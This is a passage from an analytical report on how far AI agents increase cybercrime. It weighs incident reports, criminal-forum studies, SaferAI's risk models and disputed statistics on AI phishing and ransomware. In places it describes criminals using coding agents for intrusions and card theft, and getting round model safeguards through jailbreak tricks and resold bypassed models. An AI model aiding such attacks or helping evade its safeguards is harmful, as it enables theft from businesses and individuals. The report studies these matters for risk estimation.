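| Payment processors (SOCRadar) | Ran two agent programs | 737,793 cards from three companies | About $3 per target | None; cards not seen for sale |
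| Six-hour theft (Google) | Broke in first and prepared playbooks | Thousands of credentials | Unknown | Unknown |
| JadePuffer (Sysdig) | Chose the victim, set up servers, probably supplied a password | Control of a company's database | Unknown | None possible from the ransom note |
| Indian payments (CERT-In) | Unknown | Unauthorised payments | Unknown | Several crore rupees paid out; amount kept unknown |

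Most of these attacks end with stolen data, which a criminal still has to sell or use. None is a clear test of whether agents make it worthwhile to read through thousands of cheap stealer logs. A criminal who did that successfully might commit many small thefts that nobody connected to one another.

### What criminals discuss on forums

Hughes and colleagues studied what criminals write to one another, using CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels over more than 15 years. They searched it for AI-related words and found 808,526 threads, of which 97,895 had started after November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. They read 3,203 of these closely: 300 picked at random, another 300 picked to cover a range of topics, and 2,603 that a small language model had flagged as being about programming or hacking with AI.

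Many of the 97,895 threads are not about AI crime, because the search included common words such as "model" and "prompt". The language model put 97% of the threads in its "other" category. About 80% of the threads it flagged were relevant, or roughly 2,100 over 37 months. This is fewer than 60 a month across all of the forums, although the model must have missed some.

The flagged threads alone would also have been misleading, because they were mostly long discussions of programming with AI. The random sample contained more of what people were using AI for day to day, and much of that was schemes that earn very little per unit. Forum members filled websites with AI-written text to collect advertising revenue, and generated e-books to sell. Some of these schemes brought in only a few hundred dollars a week and still took a lot of manual editing.

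Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion, on the forums they studied, of agents that could do the routine work of crime. Nobody seemed to be selling AI services for setting up servers, managing networks of infected computers or cashing out. If agents had removed those bottlenecks by the end of 2025, forum users had either not noticed or not mentioned it.

Chatbots advertised for crime attracted a lot of interest, but the researchers saw no significant evidence that beginners succeeded with them. The developers of one such product conceded that it was just an unrestricted chatbot, and that free methods worked as well or better. From late 2024, forum members also complained that tricks for getting round the safeguards on mainstream models stopped working within days or a week. They could download models that nobody could update to block these tricks, but those models were slower and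 less useful. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards which criminals can get round may still prevent misuse on a large scale, because they keep adding small obstacles.

Some romance fraudsters complained that lonely people were turning to chatbots instead of to them, and that the remaining targets had become suspicious of automated messages. Several recommended giving fewer victims more personal attention and charging them more, because they had found that victims would pay more for a real person when other fraudsters were automating. Chatbots may still let one fraudster run hundreds of conversations at once, as Schneier and Raghavan predicted.

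Hughes and colleagues describe a smaller forum study, which analysed 160 threads and also found many attempts to misuse mainstream AI tools but little successful use of custom criminal ones. In 2023, Lin and colleagues examined 212 services that sold access to language models with their safeguards bypassed. All of them relied on eight underlying services, so most were reselling access. The researchers got basic malicious code and phishing material from these services, but the study doesn't show what customers earned from using them.

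One study found that reports of cryptocurrency scams and abusive internet addresses both increased after ChatGPT's release. But many other things changed in those years, including the price of cryptocurrency, so the study doesn't show that AI caused the increase.

### Stand-Alone Complex and Vibercrime

Hughes and colleagues use two imagined futures to mark the limits of what AI might do to cybercrime. They call the more extreme one the "Stand-Alone Complex", after a Japanese animated series in which crime waves seem to emerge from a networked society without an organiser. In this future, agents would take over most of the services that criminals now buy from one another, and one person could use them to do the work of a criminal gang. People would still have to maintain the system and respond to the police, and gangs would compete harder for whatever remained scarce, such as infected computers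 and customers.

The milder one is "Vibercrime", from "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. Skilled criminals become somewhat more productive, and beginners produce a lot of poor software they don't understand. There may be more criminals and smaller teams, but the business works much as before.

Vibercrime mainly reduces the fixed cost of making tools. The Stand-Alone Complex also reduces the marginal cost of each attack and removes the need for outside suppliers, as Garg and Dev expect. It would therefore affect many more victims, because use of a cheap tool that still needs a skilled person for each attack is limited by that person's time.

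Hughes and colleagues found traces of both, but concluded that even Vibercrime might exaggerate what had happened by the end of 2025. The cases from 2026 are similarly mixed. Zerofot's scanner fits Vibercrime, as does Jerry's Store, a service that checked whether stolen cards still worked. Paganini (2026) reports in *Carding service Jerry's Store leak exposes 345,000 stolen payment cards* that the service exposed the cards through an insecure server its owners had set up with AI assistance. JadePuffer used an agent but had the beginner's problems expected under Vibercrime.

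The retail campaign comes closest to the Stand-Alone Complex. Agents replaced part of a gang, letting one operator run dozens of break-ins at once without an obvious need for an access broker or a team of hackers. But the Stand-Alone Complex is about entire criminal businesses, and nobody has reported who would sell the cards or turn them into money.

### How both kinds of evidence can be true

The simplest explanation for the disagreement is timing. The forum data end on 10 December 2025, and nearly all the agent cases date from 2026. Hughes and colleagues acknowledged that a major innovation could spread in 2026. Walton told Axios for *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* that by mid-2026 users of hacker forums were regularly comparing models and trading advice on prompts. This suggests growing use, but it is one analyst's impression. Repeating the forum study with 2026 data would provide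 much more convincing evidence.

The two kinds of evidence also come from different people. Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone could join, which excludes invitation-only groups and criminals who work alone. They may have missed some of the trade that has moved to chat channels. Successful criminals also have good reason not to tell competitors about a profitable method.

Hughes and colleagues reasonably argue that a real breakthrough should have produced a trade in tools and guides, because criminals who find something useful normally sell it, teach it or at least boast about it. They did see such talk in areas where AI was helping, such as mass-producing web articles. But the forums showed little sign of the transformation in cybercrime that security companies had been warning about throughout the period.

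But a trade in criminal agents may never develop if the best tools are free. The operators in the retail and payment-processor campaigns used open-source programs that anyone could download. Hughes and colleagues found that people who asked for certain automated tools were usually told to use mainstream AI products instead. The absence of a trade is therefore stronger evidence about criminals' use of agents in 2025, when fewer capable tools were available, than it would be about their use in late 2026.

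Incident reports have a different problem because investigators find some criminals much more easily than others. Every operation in Check Point's *AI Attacks Are No Longer Experimental*, a report on March and April 2026, came to light through the attacker's own errors or an AI company's monitoring, rather than the victim's defences. Researchers discovered a break-in at Mexican government agencies because the attacker's conversations with Claude were accessible online, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT*. These reports probably miss careful criminals, so they may understate how many criminals use agents and how successful the best of them are.

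The reports may also overstate how well a typical user does, because a security company has little reason to write about a criminal whose agents never broke in anywhere. Suppose 1,000 criminals try agents, and 20 of them get into 30 companies each while the other 980 fail. A researcher who read posts by 100 of these criminals, chosen at random, would expect only two of them to have succeeded, and those two might not have mentioned it. A security company that found the servers of three successful criminals would report 90 victims. Both accounts would be accurate, but neither would show that there were 600 victims in all or that 98% of the criminals had failed.

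The best reason to take the incidents seriously despite the forum evidence is that one person with agents can attack hundreds of companies, so crime can increase sharply even if most criminals gain nothing. In the retail case, Gambit also found stolen card data and checked some of the infected websites itself, so the evidence doesn't depend only on a criminal's boasts.

Companies have commercial incentives when they present such cases, which is a reason for caution. Gambit Security described the Mexican break-in while announcing that it had raised $61 million from investors. That announcement gives the number of government bodies breached as ten, while VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* gives it as nine. The logs appear to show heavy use of AI, with 5,317 commands executed from 1,088 prompts, or about five per prompt. They can't show whether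 the attacker would have managed the same theft with ordinary tools and more time.

Hardly any report addresses that comparison. One exception is eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*. Many of the coding tool's commands failed at first, and the hackers had to refine their instructions. Gambit's Sela estimated that AI had made them "30, 40, 50 percent faster". This is an expert's guess, but it is far below the tenfold savings used in many of the earlier examples. Working 50% faster cuts the labour in each attack by a third. In the square-root version of Herley's model, cutting the cost of a failed attempt by a third, from $20 to $13.33, would raise the number of victims from 50 to 75, whereas a tenfold cut would raise it to 500.

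Other estimates are larger. Axios reports that the security company Sygnia investigated a lone hacker who used AI to finish an attack in 72 hours that would normally have taken weeks. CERT-In reports a drop from days to a few hours. These figures measure the total time an attack took, which can fall because the criminal does less work or because agents do several jobs at once. In the retail campaign, the scanner did 633 hours of work in 195 hours by running several scans at once. This made the scanning more than three times faster but did not reduce the cost of each scan.

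Conor Sherman of Sysdig told Axios that attackers were now going after targets they might once have left alone. If he is right, comparing how quickly people and agents complete the same attack would miss much of how agents help criminals, because the criminals would not have tried these targets without an agent. But confirming this would require information about the targets criminals used to ignore, and incident reports rarely include it.

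## How can the size of the effect be estimated?

Incident reports describe single attacks, and forum studies describe what some criminals talk about, so neither gives a total. To estimate how much more victims lose each year because of AI, researchers can split the loss into parts, estimate how AI changes each part, and multiply the results. The AI safety non-profit SaferAI made a detailed attempt in December 2025, when it published models of nine kinds of cyberattack. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a plain-language account of the method, starts with how often attacks happen, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Splitting the first of these in two gives

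yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

### A starting point without AI

SaferAI first estimated these inputs for a world in which AI gives criminals no useful help. One model covers ransomware groups of about ten people that attack small and medium-sized companies. SaferAI assumed ten such groups, each making 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success per attempt and about $0.8 million in damage per success. Multiplying these figures gives about $102 million in damage a year.

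An attack has to get through several stages, such as entering the network, gaining administrator rights and spreading to other computers, so its chance of success is the chances for each stage multiplied together. The ransomware model has nine stages that can fail, each with a 50% to 90% chance of success once the previous one has succeeded, and the whole attack succeeds only 6.4% of the time. An AI that raised the chance of entering the network from 60% to 75% would raise the yearly loss by a quarter, if nothing else changed.

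About $650,000 of the damage is the victim's cost of recovery. The other $165,000 is the ransom averaged over all victims, assuming 30% of them pay about $550,000 each. Four-fifths of the loss therefore does not go to the criminal, so AI could greatly increase losses without making ransomware much more profitable.

Even these starting figures are uncertain. SaferAI estimated the number of attempts in three ways. It got 150 a year from the working time of a ten-person group, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the income a group needs to stay motivated. It settled on 200, with a plausible range of 75 to 500. Better data are hard to find because criminals rarely disclose failed attempts and victims don't notice all of them.

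### What experts think a benchmark score means

The next step links each input to a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models. SaferAI used Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which is built from real weaknesses that researchers reported for rewards. Experts estimated, for example, how likely criminals would be to get into a company's network if they had an AI that could solve a particular task and every easier one. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them.

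SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They made their estimates separately, discussed them in an online workshop and then revised them. The ransomware model alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, so the experts worked only on that one. For the other eight models, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

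A computer then combined the estimates by random sampling. It picked an expert, drew a value for every input from that expert's ranges, multiplied the values and repeated the process many times. Sampling avoids the exaggeration that comes from multiplying all the worst cases. For example, four inputs might each have a 90% chance of being within a factor of two of their best guess. Multiplying the four upper limits gives 16 times the overall best guess, but the inputs would rarely all be that high at once. If their errors are unrelated, the product has about a 90% chance of being within a factor of four of the overall best guess.

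SaferAI's ranges were much wider. For its ransomware model, the simulated experts' answers implied a most likely loss of about $103 million a year with the best AI of late 2025. The 90% range ran from $9 million to $1.7 billion, a nearly 200-fold difference.

### Results that depend on simulated experts

Expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios with the AI of late 2025. They fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts' reasoning was that AI might hinder such skilled attackers, but their ranges were also narrower than those of the starting estimates, which removed some of the rare, very large losses from the average. Part of the two declines may therefore come from the method rather than from AI.

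Losses increased most in the amateur phishing scenario, in which one person gets into a company mailbox and changes the bank details on an invoice. SaferAI also calculated volume uplift, the growth in the total number of attacks. It was largest for amateur phishing and for a data-breach scenario in which one to three people buy stolen credentials, copy an organisation's data and demand payment. The chance of success did not improve in the data-breach scenario. Herley's targeting model predicts roughly this pattern of more attacks without a better success rate when attempts get cheaper, but SaferAI's result came from a language model's estimates, so it doesn't confirm Herley's model.

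The phishing result is only weakly linked to the benchmarks, since neither benchmark tests whether an AI can write a persuasive email or keep a conversation going, as SaferAI acknowledges. The same problem affected ransom negotiations. The researchers used Cybench for these partly because it includes puzzles about encryption, but several of the human experts said they found it hard to estimate the chance that a victim would pay from such puzzles.

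For the one model that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so if the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. In SaferAI's results, the humans' estimate of the increase in losses was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'.

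The human estimates aren't necessarily right. One person gave a figure that was a third of the starting value and may have overlooked that value, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. They also disagreed about whether AI would create more ransomware groups. Some argued that the main barrier to entry is being accepted by an established brand, and pointed out that LockBit had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin.

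*Scalable Delphi* (2026) tests simulated experts more directly, by comparing their predictions of how often AI agents succeed on security benchmarks with published results. This can catch bad forecasters, but a simulated expert that predicts benchmark scores well may still be wrong about how much criminals will steal. At a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants worried about the lack of evidence that simulated experts work, but wanted to test them because human experts are scarce and expensive. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring uplift in trials with people, then training a statistical model to predict it for new AI models from their benchmark scores. That would replace some of the guesswork with data, at least for tasks that researchers can safely ask people to do.

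SaferAI advises against basing decisions directly on its numbers without further validation, and suggests using them to compare risks and set priorities. Even the comparisons need caution, because eight of the nine scenarios rely entirely on simulated experts to estimate the effect of AI.

### The benchmarks have moved

SaferAI treated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 55% on Cybench as the best AI performance at the time. According to AI World, scores rose from about 17% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 100% for Claude Mythos Preview, which solved every puzzle on the first attempt. Anthropic had already said the benchmark was no longer useful for tracking progress. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own set of narrow cybersecurity tests, with tasks that run up to 12 hours. It found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest ones.

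SaferAI had also modelled a hypothetical AI that could solve the hardest tasks SaferAI selected from both benchmarks. An AI can now solve the selected Cybench tasks. In the ransomware model, the most likely annual loss, based on simulated experts' estimates, rose from $103 million with the AI of late 2025 to $196 million with the hypothetical one. If the model were right, losses from this kind of attack should be rising towards about twice their late-2025 level. But once an AI scores 100% on a benchmark, the method can't measure further progress, and experts would have to start again with a harder one.

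Harder benchmarks may still measure the wrong thing. Saxe argues in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* that the difficulty of finding software weaknesses doesn't hold most attackers back in most of their work. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) likewise argues that weaknesses are plentiful and that attackers have been short of people. If both are right, a rising score for finding weaknesses partly measures progress in something criminals already had enough of. A test of how many stolen mailboxes an agent could search in a day would reveal more about credential crime.

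### Why are there not already more attacks?

The Golden Gate Institute for AI starts from what limits crime today. If criminals carry out 1,000 attacks of some kind each week, it reasons, something must be stopping them from carrying out 2,000. The institute therefore expects a large increase only if AI helps with every limiting step.

Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* describes two kinds of limit on attacks. One is a step that gets harder the more often criminals do it, such as finding another company with a particular weakness. The other is a response that grows with the number of attacks, as when victims become more careful or police take an interest. The institute calls these thermostatic effects because they bring attacks back down, as a thermostat does with temperature.

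According to one expert on the institute's panel, when a new and cheap way into company networks appears, ransomware groups all use it at once and run out of vulnerable victims within a couple of weeks. Agents that let them work twice as fast might end the spike in attacks in one week instead of two, with about the same number of victims. The extra speed would raise the total only if it let criminals reach companies that would otherwise have fixed the weakness in time.

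For targeted phishing, the institute identifies five limiting steps: choosing targets, writing to them, moving through a network, gaining higher access rights and finding valuable data. Fraud against individuals doesn't need the two network steps. The institute therefore expects agents to increase broad attacks on individuals, especially attacks that require a conversation, sooner than attacks on companies. It is less sure that attacks on rich individuals will grow, because the number of such targets is limited.

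This fits the argument that agents make less valuable victims worth attacking. However, the institute's table for targeted phishing lists no bottleneck in turning access into money, and suggests that agents could make the transfers. If money mules are the main limit on theft from bank accounts, removing the five bottlenecks the institute lists would leave that limit in place. The analysis gives no numbers, and the institute describes the wider report, *AI and Cybersecurity*, as an early, partial draft.

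### Pricing each stage of an attack

In Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that the main danger is a collapse in the cost of attack stages that used to take a lot of time or skill. They propose tracking the cost of a "basket of cyber goods", meaning a set of typical attacks, just as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods.

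To choose which types of attack to study, the researchers examined over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Some involved ordinary tasks in credential crime, such as automating logins to a compromised account, copying data out of Gmail accounts and picking sensitive documents out of large collections. The researchers chose seven types of attack, including phishing, and used breach records and expert interviews to find the most costly stages of each. They then tested whether an AI could do the work in those stages.

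Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model, solved 11 of 50 challenges. It succeeded 40% of the time at avoiding detection, but only about 6% of the time at exploiting software weaknesses. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI mainly let attackers work faster and at a larger scale. The scores are out of date, but anyone with access to the challenges could repeat the test on a newer model.

The framework would be especially useful for studying credential crime if it produced actual costs. Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring how long an AI takes, how reliable it is and how easily it can repeat a job on many targets, and combining these into a "cost differential score". But their main results are success rates, which are the same whether an AI solves a challenge for a cent or for twice the price of a human.

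A fixed basket also doesn't account for criminals switching to cheaper attacks. In a hypothetical example, two attacks each cost $100 and criminals use them equally often. If AI cuts the cost of the first to $40, the cost of the basket falls by 30%, but if every criminal then switches to the first attack, their costs fall by 60%. The researchers plan to update the basket, but this would capture the switch only after it had happened.

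The Golden Gate Institute praises the DeepMind work as far more detailed than its own, but notes that the work omits money laundering and how defenders respond. The data on AI misuse also come from the activity of known government-backed hacking groups, which may have little need to launder money.

### A worked estimate for credential crime

The three approaches can be combined. Cheaper attempts change the inputs to SaferAI's formula, and the Golden Gate Institute's question helps identify a limit on the result. The figures below are all invented, and the loss includes only the money that thieves take.

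| Input | Before agents | Change | With agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves | 1,000 | × 1.5 | 1,500 |
| Attempts per thief per year | 1,000 | × 10 | 10,000 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 1% | × 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Loss per success | $500 | × 0.8 | $400 |
| Yearly loss | $5 million | × 6 | $30 million |

The chance of success and the loss per success fall because thieves now also try poorer prospects, but losses still rise sixfold.

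Now suppose thieves already move as much money as their mules and other cash-out channels can handle, $5 million a year, and can expand that capacity by only 30%. Annual losses then rise to at most $6.5 million, or 1.3 times the original amount. Thieves could get into 75,000 accounts but, at $400 each, could empty only about 16,000 of them.

The type of limit also matters. If each mule can receive a fixed number of transfers, a 30% increase allows 13,000 thefts instead of 10,000. At $400 each, those thefts total $5.2 million, a rise of only 4%. Thieves could still reach $6.5 million by choosing accounts that hold an average of $500.

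### Which inputs matter most

The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at the values above. The ranges are also invented, except for the lowest figure for attempts, which matches one investigator's guess that AI had made a group of hackers up to 50% faster.

| Input changed | Range tried | Change in losses with no cash-out limit | Change if cash-out can grow by only 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
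| Thieves | × 1 to × 3 | × 4 to × 12 | × 1.3 throughout |
| Attempts per thief | × 1.5 to × 30 | × 0.9 to × 18 | × 0.9 to × 1.3 |
| Chance of success | × 0.1 to × 1 | × 1.2 to × 12 | × 1.2 to × 1.3 |
| Loss per success | × 0.4 to × 1.2 | × 3 to × 9 | × 1.3 throughout |

The number of attempts has the largest effect on estimated losses unless cash-out is limited, in which case almost nothing else in the table makes a difference. Even with a much better estimate of attempts, the estimate of losses could be wrong by a factor of four or five if cash-out turned out to be at capacity.

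SaferAI's method of dividing the credit gives the same ranking for the original sixfold rise. Because the inputs multiply, the method compares their logarithms:

share of the change = ln(multiplier) ÷ sum of the sizes of all the logarithms

Attempts account for 64% of the total, new thieves for 11%, the lower chance of success for −19% and the lower loss per success for −6%. In SaferAI's own nine models, attempts per attacker were never the largest factor. Its simulated experts predicted that the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure would stop criminals from attacking much more often. The tenfold increase in attempts is therefore the most disputable assumption in the example.

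Changing one input at a time also exaggerates the uncertainty, because some inputs move together. In the table's lowest result, losses fall by 10% when attempts rise only 1.5-fold, but thieves who made so few extra attempts would have little reason to accept targets half as good. In the square-root version of Herley's model, a thief who makes ten times as many attempts finds about 3.2 times as many victims. If the chance of success follows that rule, losses rise 1.5-fold when attempts rise 1.5-fold, 3.8-fold when they rise tenfold and 6.6-fold when they rise 30-fold, a much narrower range than the table's 0.9 to 18. A 50% increase in the number of thieves would also raise losses by less than 50% if the thieves competed for the same accounts.

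### Which inputs anyone has measured

Researchers have measured the cost of an attempt fairly well for phishing emails, and the cost of an attempted break-in at an online retailer is known from one recovered server. The number of attempts is harder to establish. The criminal behind the retail campaign launched 105 attacks in six days, more than half of what SaferAI assumed a ten-person ransomware group would manage in a year. Retail break-ins differ from ransomware attacks, and investigators are more likely to notice unusually active criminals, but the case shows that a tenfold rise in attempts is possible for at least some people.

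The chance of success is less certain, because the phishing experiments ended when the target clicked. Nobody has a reliable count of thieves either. Counting forum accounts is a poor substitute, since one person can have several and many criminals have none.

Police complaints and insurance claims give some information about losses, but they mostly do not show what AI contributed. *AI is reshaping cyber risk* (2026), by the cyber insurer Resilience, reports that the biggest AI attacks of the half-year, including JadePuffer's, did not affect the claims the company received. The company still believes that AI is making phishing and similar deception much more effective. Its claims come from insured organisations, so they reveal little about small thefts from consumers.

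The data on cash-out capacity are the weakest. Cisco's estimate of the number of stolen credentials per mule is at least 15 years old and predates Zelle. Even a current count of mules would not be enough to estimate capacity, which also depends on how many transfers each mule can handle and how much stolen money moves through cryptocurrency instead.

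## What evidence would distinguish real uplift from hype?

Because so little of this has been measured, a few striking numbers have had a lot of influence. Two that spread widely in 2025 do not measure uplift: the claim that AI phishing works 4.5 times as well as ordinary phishing, and the claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks.

### Where the 54% came from

In its annual *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft (2025) wrote that AI-automated phishing emails got a click rate of 54%, compared with 12% for "standard attempts", and that AI could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. The click rates have no footnote, but the profitability claim, two sentences later, has one citing the experiment in which Heiding and colleagues phished 101 people. The paper on that experiment contains all three numbers.

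Human experts in the experiment also got 54%, so AI had no advantage over them. The 12% came from a spam email that the researchers had toned down until email programs stopped blocking it, so the 4.5-fold difference is between tailored emails and generic spam. The AI tool also had some help, because participants had stated their university and field of study when they signed up.

Each group had about 25 people, so the comparison is between roughly 14 clicks and three. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 14. The later, much larger university test found a ratio of only about 2.5.

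News coverage strayed further from the figure's source. The headline of PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* compares AI phishing with "human ones". TechCabal's *AI writes better scam emails than humans; here's why that matters* (2025) credits the discovery to Microsoft researchers and also describes the 12% as the rate for human-written emails. SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* stays closer to Microsoft's wording by referring to "conventional phishing attempts", but it took the numbers from another news site.

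Microsoft's own later versions dropped the experiment altogether. In Microsoft's *New cyberthreats such as AI-enhanced phishing can boost the profitability of attacks* (2025), a press release, AI-enhanced campaigns "now achieve" 54%. By the following spring, in Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026), the company was writing "we are seeing click-through rates reach 54%" and calling this a 450% increase. (Going from 12% to 54% is an increase of 350%, which is the figure Heiding and colleagues gave.)

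A result from one small experiment was presented as an observation about real criminals, apparently without new data. Microsoft screens about five billion emails a day and may have seen something similar, but the two figures match the experiment's to the percentage point and almost certainly came from it. The 50-fold increase in profit wasn't observed either, since it depends on conversion rates borrowed from legitimate marketing.

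### The paper that blamed AI for 80% of ransomware

The second number came from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a 2025 working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues. Two of the four researchers worked in the cybersecurity group at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a security company. They examined 2,811 ransomware incidents from 2023 and 2024 and attributed 2,272 (80.83%) to "AI-enabled" criminals. In their summary, they turned this into a claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks.

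The paper lists eight ransomware groups, whose incidents add up to exactly 2,272. Siegel and colleagues therefore seem to have classified each group as using AI or not, and then counted everything the group did. The sources they cite beside the list are these:

| Group | Incidents | Source cited |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV/BlackCat, BlackBasta | 1,707 | US government security advisories |
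| Akira | 314 | An article predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
| Cactus | 93 | A security company's account of detecting one infection |
| DragonForce | 84 | A web page about an attack on one company |
| FunkSec | 74 | An analysis of an allegedly AI-powered group |

Gooding (2025) reports in *Security community slams MIT-linked report claiming AI powers 80% of ransomware* that none of the government advisories the MIT-linked report cites mention AI. Without the four groups whose link to AI rests on those advisories, the share of ransomware incidents attributed to groups using AI falls from 81% to 20%. The article cited for Akira is a forecast for 2025, so it can't support a claim about 2023 and 2024 either. Only the source for FunkSec has a title about a group already using AI, and FunkSec accounts for 2.6% of the incidents.

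The method would be flawed even with better sources. If a group used a chatbot once to translate a ransom note, the method would count all of the group's attacks as AI-driven, including those from before it had the chatbot.

The number circulated for months before many people checked it. In September 2025, Sivesind wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that the statistic "isn't theoretical" and that AI had powered the attacks. The backlash came in late October. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), the security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper behind the statistic "absolutely ridiculous". He said that he monitored many of the groups and that the claim about them was untrue. He also pointed out that the paper described Emotet, malware that had been gone for years, as AI-driven. Another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, said he had laughed at the paper's title and even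 more at its methodology.

MIT Sloan replaced the paper with a note saying it was being updated. Siegel told reporters that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare. Those points are much easier to defend than the title's claim that 80% of ransomware attacks are AI-driven.

Beaumont's argument from the causes of break-ins also proves less than he suggests, because investigators would record a login from an infostealer as the cause whether a person or an AI agent had picked it out of the stealer logs. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, he says that incident responders still trace break-ins to "the classics", such as unpatched devices and logins from infostealers. This is good evidence against a new kind of AI ransomware, but it doesn't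 show whether agents are choosing the stolen logins.

### What each explanation predicts

A better test starts from what each of four explanations predicts. Agents might have caused a large uplift. Criminals might use agents for work they would have done anyway, without committing more crime. Agents might help criminals while better defences cancel the gain. Or agents might make no material difference. In the table, "steady" means a measure continues its earlier trend, and losses per user are total losses divided by the number of account holders, including those who lost nothing.

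| What to measure | Large uplift | AI use without more crime | Uplift offset by defence | No material effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential prices and sales | More mixed logs sold; prices could go either way | Sales steady | More logs tried, but each worth less | Steady |
| Time from theft to use | Shorter | Shorter | Shorter | Steady |
| Share of stolen logins tried | Much higher | Steady | Higher | Steady |
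| Value and language of victims | More poor victims and neglected languages | Same victims | More attempts on them, few thefts | Same victims |
| Success per attempt | Lower overall, steady or higher on similar accounts | Steady | Lower, even on similar accounts | Steady |
| Demand for human labour | Lower for reading and talking, higher for cash-out | Lower for reading and talking | Lower for reading and talking | Steady |
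| Mule fees | Higher, unless agents also recruit mules | Higher if mules are the bottleneck, otherwise steady | Higher if banks close mule accounts sooner | Steady |
| Losses per user | Higher | Steady | Steady | Steady |

No single row in the table distinguishes all four explanations. The time from theft to use, which gets a lot of attention in incident reports, would shorten under three of them. Losses per user distinguish a large uplift from the other three explanations, but not those three from one another.

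Finding out whether agents let thieves try more stolen logins requires counting attempts as well as losses. Suppose, with invented figures, that thieves have 1,000 stolen logins, try 100 and succeed with ten. If agents take over the same work, there are still ten thefts. If agents try 500 logins but better defences cut the success rate from 10% to 2%, there are also ten thefts. Losses are the same in both cases, but in the second they would jump if the defences failed or if thieves found people who lacked them.

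The success rate per attempt can fall because defences improve or because thieves try worse targets, so it is more useful to track the rate among similar accounts, such as English-speaking bank customers with the same balance and login checks. If thieves succeed less often against those customers, defences have probably improved, but if only the overall rate falls, thieves are probably trying worse targets.

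Data on money mules' fees could help explain flat losses. Gangs that can access more bank accounts than they can empty should compete for mules by offering them a larger cut. Recruiters state the cut in their job offers, so researchers could collect it.

### How a few answers can dominate a loss survey

Losses per user are the hardest row to fill in. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains why survey estimates of these losses are so unreliable.

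If researchers ask 1,000 people about their losses and scale the answers up to a population of 200 million, each dollar reported adds $200,000 to the national estimate, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion. In a 2006 survey of about 5,000 people, the US Federal Trade Commission excluded two implausible answers. Including them would have added $37.3 billion and tripled the total.

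Large errors in reported losses push the estimate up, because a victim can overstate a loss by any amount but can't report less than zero. Florêncio and Herley compare this with surveys in which men report three to nine times as many opposite-sex partners as women do, mostly because a few men claim 100 or more.

Few people are victims, so survey estimates about them rest on far fewer responses than the total sample size. In one survey of 4,000 people, 4.25% had been victims of identity theft, and 1.7% of those, or about three people, had been phished. Victims may also be more likely than others to respond. If they are five times as likely, the survey will overstate their share of the population about fivefold.

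False answers distort surveys of rare crimes in particular. Suppose that 1% of people lost money to thieves who used agents, and another 1% wrongly say they did. A survey would show a rate of 2%. If the true rate then doubled, the survey would show 3%, so a 100% increase would look like a 50% one. The error could easily be worse for crimes involving agents than for older crimes, because few victims can tell whether an agent read their email.

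Florêncio and Herley suggest checking the ratio of the average loss to the median loss. For American household wealth, which is very unequal, that ratio is about four, and they argue that anything higher would require an impractically large sample. They also advise ignoring any survey that gives only an average or a total. Their examples are from before 2011, but the same arithmetic applies to a 2026 survey about AI fraud.

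### What official figures can show

The FBI adds up the losses in the complaints it receives instead of extrapolating from a survey sample, so one false answer can't add billions to the total. Reported losses from account takeover in 2025 came to about $1 per US resident. Many victims never file a complaint, so actual losses are higher, but the trend in reported losses is still informative if the share of victims who file stays about the same.

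The total is still a poor way to detect the kind of uplift agents seem most likely to cause. In older FBI data that Florêncio and Herley cite, the average loss was $5,580 and the median was $575. They calculate that, with losses this uneven, the top 1% of complainants would account for about 78% of the money. At that average, 10,000 complaints add up to $55.8 million. If agents then robbed another 5,000 people of $200 each, the number of victims would rise by half and the total by less than 2%. A single large theft could hide the change completely. The number of victims and the median loss would show the change much better.

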